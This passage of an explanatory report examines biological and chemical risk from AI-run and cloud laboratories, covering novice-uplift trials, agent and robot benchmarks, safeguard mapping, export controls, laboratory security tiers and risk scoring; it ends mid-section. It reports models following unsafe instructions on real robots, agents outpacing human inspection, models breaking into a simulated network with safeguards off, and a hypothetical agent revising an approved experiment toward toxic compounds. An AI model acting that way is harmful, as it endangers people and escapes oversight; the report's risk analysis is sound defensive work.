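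The other Toronto demonstration makes latent capability harder to assess. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop procedures that nobody had programmed into the laboratory. The agent built a virtual copy of the room, planned the robots' movements there and refined them on the real machines. After a person supplied some initial information and approved the plan, the agent made a plate of quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) using 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 stages of robotic plate handling. In another test, the agent found that a device lacked a holder for vials, so it designed one, printed it and had a robot install it.

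A reviewer's list of everything a laboratory's robots can do may therefore be out of date a month later. People still had to mix the starting solutions by hand, supervise the agent while it developed new skills and settle some disagreements between agents. The most ambitious demonstrations, such as carrying samples between the floors of a building, took place only in simulation.

Bai and colleagues also describe problems that a case could use. Some equipment failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not tell success from failure. Agents worked too fast for people to inspect everything they did. The team warns against relying on a model to refuse unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have followed such instructions in tests on real robots. Their system limits the robots' speed and stops them if they hit something, but these measures do not address chemical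 hazards.

A case in which nobody is in the building for long periods is still hard to justify. "Dark" laboratories are meant to keep running and handle their own faults, but the review *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes reliable recovery from faults as still immature.

### How many cloud laboratories there are

A case can also fail by overstating how many cloud laboratories exist. In 2025, RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations in five countries. Most appear to run their machines for their own use, and only a handful, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, sell access to outside scientists. On Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, the writer Rob Reid said that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories and called them a major emerging source of biological risk.

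The number matters a great deal in a story where a customer goes from one laboratory to the next until somebody accepts a dangerous order. Suppose that each of n laboratories has the same probability p of accepting it, regardless of what the others do. Then

P(at least one accepts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 percent, the customer has a 99 percent chance of succeeding with a hundred laboratories but only a 23 percent chance with five. An author who assumes a hundred laboratories will conclude that screening by individual laboratories is nearly useless. If the author assumes five, it looks worthwhile to improve the checks at each one and have them warn each other about suspicious customers.

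Becoming a customer of a cloud laboratory also takes time and money. Contracts with one provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each company has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff usually help new customers adapt their procedures to the machines, which would give the staff many chances to ask what the work is for.

Cloud laboratories generally suit procedures that customers can express through an established set of operations, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). If a pathway depends on a lot of improvisation, the case's author needs to explain why anyone would attempt it in a cloud laboratory.

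### What happened when novices tried

The best measurement of how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. About half could use the internet, but not chatbots. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Neither group received written procedures, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

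Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That is an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, but with nine successes altogether, a difference that small could easily be chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. A case would stay close to this evidence if a chatbot from mid-2025 saved a beginner a week on a single task, but would go well beyond it if the chatbot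 turned the beginner into a capable virologist.

The trial was less sensitive than planned because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The tasks also left out much of what a real project would involve, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find suppliers, and attempted the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Some tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. But participants could work only four hours a day and could not study the subject at home, as a determined person surely would.

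The study's main limitation for assessing AI-run laboratories is that its participants did everything by hand. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply when people combine language models with tools that automate laboratory work. No one has tested whether a novice with an AI agent and a cloud laboratory would do better than a novice at a bench.

The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. No comparable trial appears to have tested the models of late 2026, so any change in how much AI helps has to be inferred from studies of computer-based tasks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital biology tasks as novices with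 only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution is still a substantial barrier.

Newer models also still make many mistakes in planning. Participants in the trial had particular trouble with cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning this kind of work, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting passed between 27 and 43 percent of the time, depending on the part of the test. The tasks differ from the trial's, so these figures do not show how much a novice would gain by switching to the newer model. But they suggest that if an agent in a case gets a complicated plan right on the first attempt, the case should explain how.

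### What agents can do with software and robots

A novice using an integrated system does not need to understand the chem-bio models if the agent can operate them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study from June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents managed the initial steps, and the researchers thought this could reduce the expertise a user needs. They also recommended testing separately whether agents can design things with these tools.

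Some evidence already exists that AI can do harmless design tasks. Chan and colleagues cite proteins that Claude designed autonomously to attach to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that they worked. A case could reasonably include an AI agent that designs a useful protein. A case in which the agent successfully designs something dangerous needs a separate argument, because a dangerous design might need many properties besides attaching to a target.

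The link from agent to robot has been easier to measure. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write code to make a small laboratory robot join fragments of DNA by a standard method. A program graded the code on criteria such as correct volumes and incubation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten of their runs. Nine biologists, each with at least two years of Python experience and given up to five hours, averaged 0.20 out of 1. They made both biological and programming mistakes, so their low average reflects how few people are good at both.

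The researchers then used code from an older model, o4-mini-high, to run a real robot. A person set up the experiment, told the model what was in each container and showed it photographs of the robot's work surface. If the code failed to run, the person gave the model the error message and asked for a correction. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

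The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. The researchers suspect that it often failed to check its code thoroughly when working alone, whereas in the laboratory someone kept giving it the errors until the code ran. Stand-in tests can therefore underestimate what a person and a model can achieve together. They can also overestimate how much success on a harmless task would carry over to a dangerous one.

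The robot task used a well-documented method and a commercial kit, which is close to ideal for an agent. Agents have more trouble with less familiar equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which agents operated a type of high-resolution microscope, and good answers to questions about the field did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work. An exam score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can run an instrument, so an author whose case includes this should look for a test on that kind of instrument.

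### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. Two historical studies are central to the view that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined state weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States, and found that money, materials and documents were not enough for a programme to succeed. Much of the relevant skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and secrecy and poor management could prevent those teams from sharing what they knew, even in programmes with very large budgets.

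Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), partly by interviewing scientists about how they had done their work. Many people had taken one well-known experiment as proof that published information was now enough to make a virus. Vogel found that the scientists who ran it had relied on experience built up in their own laboratory, which their published method did not fully convey. If she and Ouagrham-Gormley are right, a case that gives its attacker perfect instructions still leaves out much of what the attacker needs.

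In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper from December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much faith in this barrier. They examine, as an analogue, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, along with earlier attempts to document the steps for producing viruses. From these examples they list what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that language models can describe those elements. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case involving a virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, the models could already guide a motivated person.

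The Norwegian case refutes the claim that such work is impossible without a team or a long apprenticeship, since one success is enough to do so. It is much weaker evidence about how often people would succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who did, and people who fail at such projects may never come to anyone's attention. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology, where cells can die or become contaminated without a beginner knowing why. Many participants in the novice trial also found that accurate instructions are only part of the task.

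The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was expected to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, so people can evidently learn some practical skills from video, without a written description or a teacher in the room. Cloning was much harder than expected, but some of the difficulty came from choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, and people can write that knowledge down. Better models could remove that part of the difficulty without improving anyone's manual skill.

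The kind of person in the case also matters. Chan and colleagues expect lone individuals to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine these with their existing skills and equipment. An insider may need little technical help, and can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. The weedkiller story involves a legitimate chemistry group, so the need for tacit knowledge is hardly an obstacle.

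Automation changes where practical skill is needed. Ginkgo's customers do not have to pipette, but its staff had to notice that ingredients were forming solids and work out how to stop it. In Toronto, an operator had to help set the depth of a needle because the cameras could not show it clearly enough. Someone misusing a laboratory like this would rely on skilled people who might ask what the experiment was for. A case that leaves those people out needs an explanation of who or what does their work.

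Some of that skill may soon be easier to copy. When Bai and colleagues' agent found a reliable way to perform a movement, it saved the method as a program that could run without the language model. One program loaded a plate into an instrument designed for human hands, which required positioning the plate to within a fraction of a millimetre. The team wants laboratories to share these programs, although each laboratory would still need to test them on its own equipment.

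## How are cases used to find gaps in safeguards?

Analysts use hypothetical cases to find missing safeguards in two main ways. They can follow a pathway to harm step by step and ask what would stop it at each point, or they can assume that someone has already taken control of the laboratory and ask what it could then make. The two methods give different results, partly because only the first depends on the analyst thinking of the right pathway.

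### Following a pathway

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the pathway method to two general cases. In one, someone deliberately makes a pathogen or toxin and releases it. In the other, an accident during legitimate research exposes somebody. Neither case has a named attacker, laboratory or agent, so they are closer to templates than to the weedkiller story.

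Both pathways begin with planning, done only on paper or on a computer. The attacker decides to pursue a weapon, while the scientist forms a hypothesis. Both then gather information and may design something, and a university scientist usually has to apply for a grant. In the physical phase, both obtain materials and do the laboratory work. An outbreak may then start if the attacker deliberately releases the agent or the scientist's containment fails. The research pathway can also lead to a published finding that turns out to be an information hazard.

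Batalis matched existing safeguards, and others that experts had proposed, to the steps they would affect. Some serve both cases, such as controls on risky materials, which can hinder an attacker and reduce unintentional misuse, and epidemic preparation, which helps however an outbreak begins. Others serve only one case. Intelligence and police work can interrupt a secret weapons project, while biosafety training and grant conditions reach people who are trying to follow the rules. Disease surveillance appears twice because it might deter an attacker who expects to be caught and would speed up the response to an outbreak.

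The mapping revealed several gaps. Most American oversight of risky research works through federal grants, so a privately funded project can avoid it. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the work. Cloud laboratories did not have to meet any biosecurity requirements, although many of the leading companies had adopted their own.

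Batalis also found that nobody had clearly defined which biological outcomes count as concerning. This gap affects several steps, because grant reviewers, DNA suppliers and AI developers each have to decide what to stop, and without a shared definition they may decide differently.

### What a map of steps can miss

A step can be unprotected even if the map shows a safeguard for it. Batalis suggested that cloud laboratories have people review and approve requested experiments and keep logs of what the machines do. The laboratory in the weedkiller story could have done both and still not prevented the technician's illness, because it reviewed only the first batch.

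The map shows research as a linear sequence of steps. Batalis notes that real research often goes back and repeats steps, but argues that the safeguards apply in any order. This holds for a restriction on buying a material, which works equally well each time, but less so for an approval given only once, before an agent starts revising the experiment.

Batalis considered AI agents that control laboratory equipment, and thought in 2024 that the worry was more realistic for chemistry than for biology. Batalis proposed applying model safeguards to the AI and material controls to the equipment and supplies. This treats an integrated system as the sum of its parts, which is the problem EBRC saw in evaluating tools separately. A list of safeguards organised by component can easily omit those on the connection between the AI and the equipment, such as a limit on how far an agent may revise an approved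 experiment.

The weedkiller story also fits neither CSET case, because nobody intended harm and the chemists did not know they were working with anything especially dangerous. Batalis acknowledges that the focus on human pathogens and toxins leaves out other harms, such as harm to plants, animals and the environment. Finding a safeguard for every step of both pathways would not show an analyst whether other routes have safeguards.

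Maps like this also go out of date when governments change the rules. Several of the safeguards Batalis listed came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month after CSET published the map.

### Following one experiment across a border

A case built around a narrower pathway lets analysts check safeguards more closely. Export controls are the main tool governments use to stop goods and knowledge from reaching foreign chemical and biological weapons programmes. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper linked to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines where these controls would apply when a customer uses a cloud laboratory abroad.

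They divided the process into a few steps. First, the customer opens an account, plans the experiment in the laboratory's software and perhaps sends samples. Then the machines run the experiment while the customer watches the data and sometimes changes the instructions. Finally, the customer receives the results and occasionally a physical product.

The controls work best on physical shipments. If the customer sends a listed chemical or pathogen to a laboratory in another country, or the laboratory ships one back, the sender may need a licence. An unlisted item can also need a licence if the sender knows, or the authorities have warned, that it may be meant for a weapon.

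But suppose the weedkiller group and its cloud laboratory are in different countries, and the laboratory supplies all the chemicals, so only data crosses the border. Controls can cover technical information as well as goods, but Brockmann and colleagues think the coded instructions for an experiment are unlikely to qualify. An improved molecular structure might be exempt as basic scientific research. The rule for unlisted items would not apply either, since nobody involved suspects a weapon. The whole experiment could probably go ahead without a licence.

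Export rules are also hard to apply to a cloud laboratory's software. Customers normally use it through a website without receiving a copy, and governments disagree about whether such access counts as an export. The rules on technical assistance cover instruction, training and consulting. They might apply if the laboratory's staff help a customer design an experiment, but it is much less clear that they apply if machines do everything. This gap may widen as laboratories need fewer people.

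Prosecutors would have trouble too, because in many countries a criminal conviction for an export violation requires proof of intent. An automated laboratory records every action, which gives investigators unusually good evidence of what happened, but intent is hard to prove when people did little beyond writing the original instructions.

Brockmann and colleagues considered both states and non-state groups as possible attackers, and the type of attacker affects which safeguards look useful. Asking customers for a business address and a university affiliation might hinder a small group, but a government could place its order through a real national university. An analyst who wrote only the small-group case would overestimate how well the check works.

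They also wrote that a cloud laboratory could help with developing and testing an agent, but that large-scale production and weaponisation would remain serious obstacles, and large orders would be more likely to attract attention. Export controls do not apply when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country.

The researchers who counted 15 cloud laboratories in April 2025, as part of RAND's terrorism risk management research, looked more broadly at how the technology could help people develop and proliferate chemical or biological weapons, including by exploiting legitimate research laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues make it easier to see which rule fails and at what point, but an analyst also needs the broader view to judge whether export rules are the right ones to fix.

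A gap can stay open for years after it is found. The Australia Group is an informal body whose members coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), its delegates at a classified meeting in Paris that year received plastic pipettes and imagined moving small volumes of liquid by hand. The exercise introduced the question of what to do about cloud laboratories. Six years later, Brockmann and colleagues still recommended that the group's experts discuss how licensing applies to these laboratories.

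### When safeguards fail together

Pathways suggest that governments should put safeguards on many steps, so that an attacker who gets past one may meet another. RAND researchers took this approach in a later report. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report's nine measures would restrict sensitive information, make materials harder to obtain, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Like Batalis, the RAND team treats good public health preparation partly as a deterrent.

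The case for layers rests on multiplication. If an attacker has to pass k safeguards, and safeguard i fails with probability fᵢ, then

P(all fail) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

as long as the failures are independent. Three safeguards that each miss half of all attempts would together miss only one in eight. But failures often have a common cause. An insider with administrator access to a laboratory's computers may be able to defeat its experiment screening, its alarms and its logs at the same time. In that case the three safeguards fail about as often as one, and a map that shows them on separate steps makes the laboratory look safer than it is.

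### Assuming that someone controls the laboratory

In *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, start by asking what a laboratory could produce if it were "fully compromised". This means that an attacker controls the experiments and enough of the computer systems to bypass every safeguard. The answer is the same whether the attacker is a dishonest customer, an insider or a hacker.

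American biosafety rules and guidance mostly concern what a laboratory knowingly handles. A facility that works only with harmless organisms may therefore face few requirements, even if its machines could make something much more dangerous. A case can expose this gap by assuming that an attacker fully controls the laboratory and examining what the machines could make, without first explaining how the attacker got in.

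Smith and colleagues based the framework on published documents and 19 interviews, held between September and December 2025. The 21 participants were nine experts in biosecurity and related fields, seven people from the biotechnology industry, and five operators or scientists from automated laboratories. Earlier participants introduced the researchers to some of the later ones, which is a sensible way to recruit in a small industry but can favour people who know one another and think alike. The evidence about what the machines can do consists largely of opinions, and only five of the participants work in such laboratories.

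Most of the operators and biosecurity experts did not believe that current automated laboratories could produce pathogens without extensive work by on-site staff. Smith and colleagues conclude that most of these facilities probably cannot cause serious harm at present. They add that nobody has formally tested this, that little information about the laboratories is public, and that some facilities outside their review may be more capable.

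### The tiers

The framework sorts laboratories into three tiers. AST-0 laboratories lack the equipment to make, modify or grow living organisms, viruses, DNA or RNA, and need no special measures. AST-1 laboratories have such equipment, but nobody has found them capable of anything in the top tier. An attacker could use an AST-2 laboratory to make at least one serious human, animal or plant pathogen, or to run automated protein engineering on proteins relevant to pathogens.

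Smith and colleagues put pathogens of very different severity in AST-2 because they could not find a measurable difference in the laboratory capability needed to make them. They propose three stand-in tests to decide which laboratories belong in AST-2. Two use viruses less dangerous than those of concern, and in the third the laboratory tries to make two harmless proteins bind better.

AST-2 has two subdivisions, Low and High. A laboratory is more likely to be High if it accepts biological samples from customers, ships biological products, can produce large quantities, or could easily make a pathogen. Smith and colleagues leave the thresholds for these factors to industry and regulators.

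Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds its own:

| Type of safeguard | AST-1 | AST-2 Low adds | AST-2 High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Basic identity check, such as an institutional email address | Watchlist checks and thorough vetting | Alerts shared between laboratories; checks on the customer's owners and payments |
| Orders and experiments | Screening of ordered DNA and RNA sequences | Screening of procedures; sequencing of incoming material | Sequencing of outgoing material |
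| Cybersecurity | Basic measures, such as software updates and stronger logins for administrators | Strict limits on access to the network | Protection designed for laboratory machines; isolation from the internet; regular drills |
| Insiders | Normal practice | Background checks, updated regularly | Two people for critical tasks; continuing reliability checks |
| Independent checks | Normal practice | Outside audits and simulated attacks | Exercises that combine a bad order, an insider and a cyberattack, with a regulator observing |

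Although this is a worst-case method, it puts an unexamined laboratory in AST-1 rather than treating it as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. A facility with a dangerous latent capability would therefore have only basic safeguards until somebody tested it. Smith and colleagues expect laboratories to assess themselves voluntarily at first, with outside audits later. A company that suspected it belonged in AST-2 would have a financial reason not to assess itself thoroughly.

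The protein engineering criterion could have the opposite problem. The laboratory that improves a detergent enzyme in a closed loop already does the kind of work the criterion describes, but on a different protein. Whether the laboratory belongs in AST-2 depends on what an attacker could make it do with a more dangerous protein. The stand-in test for this is the least developed of the three, so it's hard to say how many ordinary companies would be in the top tier.

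The safeguards also have practical problems. A company whose customers submit experiments online can't easily isolate its laboratory's information systems from the internet. It is also harder to screen laboratory procedures than DNA orders, because many intermediate steps in dangerous work look routine. Smith and colleagues therefore don't rely on screening alone to detect misuse.

The framework assesses laboratories one at a time, so it has trouble with projects that someone divides among several. Each laboratory might belong in AST-1 and see nothing unusual. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this problem, and think that laboratories would need to share information, probably with help from national authorities. RAND researchers had proposed a security consortium for cloud laboratories in 2024, modelled on the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, through which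 DNA manufacturers coordinate their screening. A hypothetical case that follows a pathway through several companies makes the need for such cooperation clearer than a worst-case assessment of one building does.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long designed plants around hypothetical accidents. A plant must be able to withstand these "design-basis accidents" without endangering the public. A standard example is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor. Engineers have to show that the emergency systems would cope, even if they think such a break is very unlikely.

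Like a design-basis accident, the full-compromise assumption sets a demanding case without requiring agreement on its probability. But engineers analysing a design-basis accident count on at least some safety systems working and check whether those are good enough, while Smith and colleagues assume that none work. A closer parallel is how the US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm a release could cause if nothing were done to contain it. Under both schemes, the uncontrolled case determines how much attention a facility deserves, and the design of its protection is left until later.

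Two nuclear accidents show that planning for a worst case can draw attention away from lesser accidents, and that the case chosen may not be bad enough. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened because a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The presidential commission that investigated criticised a preoccupation with large pipe breaks, which had encouraged people to think that smaller accidents needed less analysis. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was far higher than the one the plant's owners had prepared for.

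The tiers could have the first of these problems. Smith and colleagues discuss errors such as a wrong unit conversion that causes a laboratory to make a harmful quantity of a toxin it had a good reason to produce. Such a mistake is realistic, because GPT-5 made a harmless unit conversion error in Ginkgo's laboratory. But the AST-2 criterion for making dangerous agents excludes toxins that are not infectious, so a laboratory's tier is a poor indicator of its exposure to this kind of accident.

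The tiers do not cover the weedkiller case because the framework is for biological laboratories. A laboratory that did only chemistry would be rated no higher than AST-0, where no special safeguards apply. A worst-case method does not require anyone to imagine how a disaster would happen, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as disasters.

### How much protection is worth buying

An analyst who assumes full compromise does not need to estimate how likely it is. This is a real advantage when nobody has good data, and it avoids arguments about whether a particular story is plausible. The disadvantage comes when a laboratory manager has to decide what to pay for. A safeguard that costs c a year is worth buying, on a simple view, if

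(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where L is the loss from a successful attack, and p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities of one without and with the safeguard. The worst case helps to estimate L but gives no information about the probabilities.

A worst-case estimate can still help experts decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose the worst outcome at some laboratory would cost society $10 billion, and a safeguard costs $500,000 a year. The safeguard is worth its price if it lowers the yearly probability of that outcome by more than 1 in 20,000. Experts who can't agree on the probability of an attack may be able to agree on whether the safeguard would lower it by more than that. If they can't, they at least know what they disagree about. But if the assumed loss is large enough, almost any safeguard will pass this test, including several that do the same job.

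A pathway can help the manager choose between safeguards. If hackers and dishonest customers would both have to get an experiment onto the laboratory's schedule, an independent check at that point may be worth more than an expensive improvement to customer vetting. An analyst can also use the pathway to consider whether an attacker would choose another route. Smith and colleagues say that more traditional ways of obtaining dangerous agents may currently present fewer barriers than an automated laboratory. If so, strict rules for cloud laboratories would prevent less harm than the worst case implies.

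In response to worries about cost, Smith and colleagues argue that safeguards should be proportionate to a laboratory's capabilities, with the strictest requirements for the most capable laboratories and none for those in AST-0. They point out that many DNA manufacturers adopted screening without harming their growth or profits, and that customer checks and monitoring also have ordinary business uses. They also argue that a few well-monitored automated laboratories could be safer overall than many smaller manual ones.

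This answers the charge that the framework treats every laboratory as a potential catastrophe. It doesn't fully answer the objection about cost, because a safeguard can be proportionate to what a laboratory could make but not to the chance that anyone will misuse the laboratory. The division into Low and High partly fixes this. Accepting customers' samples, for instance, gives attackers another way in, which makes misuse more likely as well as potentially worse. Smith and colleagues therefore have to consider likelihood when deciding between Low and High.

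The tiers are also untested. Smith and colleagues want volunteer laboratories to try the safeguards. They also want simulated attacks and low-risk stand-in tests to check whether the boundaries between tiers are in the right places. Until someone does this work, the framework is stronger evidence that the rules have a gap than that these safeguards would fill it.

### A premise that aged within months

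Smith and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that only highly capable hackers could fully compromise an automated laboratory, which was one reason they thought the present danger was limited. They warned that less capable hackers might also succeed as hacking tools became more powerful and easier to obtain. Their interviews had ended in December 2025, so some of their evidence was more than six months old when the paper appeared.

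*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run. In these tests, the models' safeguards were switched off, no defenders responded, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the progress of such models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

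An author can therefore no longer assume that the attacker must be a highly skilled hacker. But the models attacked a company's computers, not laboratory machines. To compromise a laboratory fully, an attacker would also have to control the instruments and have a procedure that works on them. Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that procedures need adapting to each facility. The test also removed safeguards that ordinary users of the public models face.

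The tiers still apply after this change because they never depended on the attacker's skill. A laboratory in AST-1 can make exactly what it could before. The change matters more for deciding when to act. Smith and colleagues prefer voluntary standards for now and would hold mandatory rules in reserve, partly in case capabilities advance materially. They meant capabilities in AI and hacking as well as in laboratory machines, and in hacking, at least, the advance has come sooner than someone reading their paper in July might have expected.

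## Can invented cases be scored and compared?

An official with ten invented cases and enough money to address only two has to rank them. People can rate each case on a scale, estimate the probability of every step in its pathway, or ask experts how likely the outcome is. Analysts in other fields have used all of these methods for decades, so their weaknesses are well known.

### RAND's scoring tool

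RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), by Adeline Williams and colleagues, covers the use of AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses. One layer of the tool rates how severe a change would be, and the other rates the capability of the person or group trying to make it. The paper illustrates the scoring with hypothetical cases.

It makes sense to rate these separately, because how alarming a change is can depend on who is using it. A student with a borrowed lab bench and a government laboratory with a hundred staff might get the same design from an AI model, but perhaps only the laboratory could make and test it. An analyst could also use the second layer to record uplift. If a cloud laboratory and an AI agent let the student do work that used to take a hundred staff, the capability rating should go up while the severity rating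 stays the same.

Invented cases are convenient for demonstrating a tool like this because their author controls the facts. A user can replace the student with the government laboratory, keep everything else the same and see whether the score moves in the right direction. Real incidents rarely differ in only one respect. But nobody knows the true risk of an invented case, so this comparison can't show that a score is correct.

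It is easier to check whether different people give the same case the same score. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two scorers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of cases but would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4, a middling result. Without a check like this, a reader can't tell whether two scores differ because of the cases or because of the scorers.

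Scorers who agree perfectly could still share a mistake, especially if they trained in the same field. Del Castello and Willis (2025) demonstrated another RAND method in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities* and called it transparent and repeatable. They suggested that later work include a wider range of experts.

### Scoring real software instead

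The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scores existing software. Zakaria (2026), who co-wrote the index, explained the method in a talk, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of biological tool, one of which covers experimental design, simulation and automation. They found 1,131 tools and chose 57 to represent the most advanced. They rated each of the 57 on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score.

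RAND reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "red", meaning a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 were rated "amber", meaning they should be reviewed individually. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Developers can't withdraw fully open-source tools once they have released them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such tools made up 61.5 percent of the highest-risk group, which works out at eight of the 13.

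Nearly a quarter of the 57 tools were red, but the team had picked those 57 because they were advanced. The index therefore gives no reason to think that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The scores also depend on availability, so a powerful tool that its developer shares with a few trusted researchers could score lower than a weaker one that anyone can download.

Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution, since a public list of the most misusable software would be an information hazard, but it stops other teams from scoring the same tools and comparing results.

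The scores also become outdated quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that will keep adding new tools. Only trusted government users will have access to its detailed results. Developers will be able to enter a model's characteristics into a calculator and get an estimate of its risk, though RAND says the estimate will not certify that the model is safe.

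A score for one tool is a poor guide to an integrated system, and Zakaria shared EBRC's concern about what happens when someone combines tools. Chan and colleagues, who sort biological AI into risk tiers, say that a tier depends on context and describe their tiers as a heuristic rather than a validated scoring system. Someone writing a case could use the index to choose a believable tool, but would still have to work out what happens when they connect it to an agent and a laboratory.

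### Multiplying along a pathway

Neither a red rating nor a severity score is a probability. To get one from a case, an analyst can estimate the chance of each step in the pathway and multiply:

P(harm) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the probability of the second step given that the first has happened, and so on.

The weedkiller story has roughly five steps. The laboratory's software lets an agent revise an experiment after approval, the agent moves toward compounds poisonous to people, nobody reviews the revisions, the machines make one of the compounds, and a technician is exposed to enough of it to fall ill. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Many readers would guess higher because of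 the conjunction fallacy.

If each step has a probability of 0.7 instead, the result is about 0.17. An analyst who thinks each step is a bit more likely than not therefore gets more than five times the risk of an analyst who thinks each step has an even chance. It would be hard to defend either figure over the other. If analysts can say only that each probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the result could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.17, a roughly 70-fold range.

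This is the worst case, because it requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, some errors cancel out. Nine times out of ten, the result then falls between about 0.01 and 0.06, a range of only a factor of six. But the same analyst usually estimates all the steps, and someone who overrates AI agents at one step will probably overrate them at the others.

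The number of steps also affects the answer more than it should. Any step can be split in two, as when "nobody reviews the revisions" becomes "no reviewer is on duty" and "no automatic alert goes out". The smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but a person who is unsure may write 0.5 for each again. Going from five steps to ten then lowers the answer from 0.03 to 0.001, although the story hasn't changed. A sceptic can make almost any event look negligible this way, often without meaning to.

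### Steps that change together

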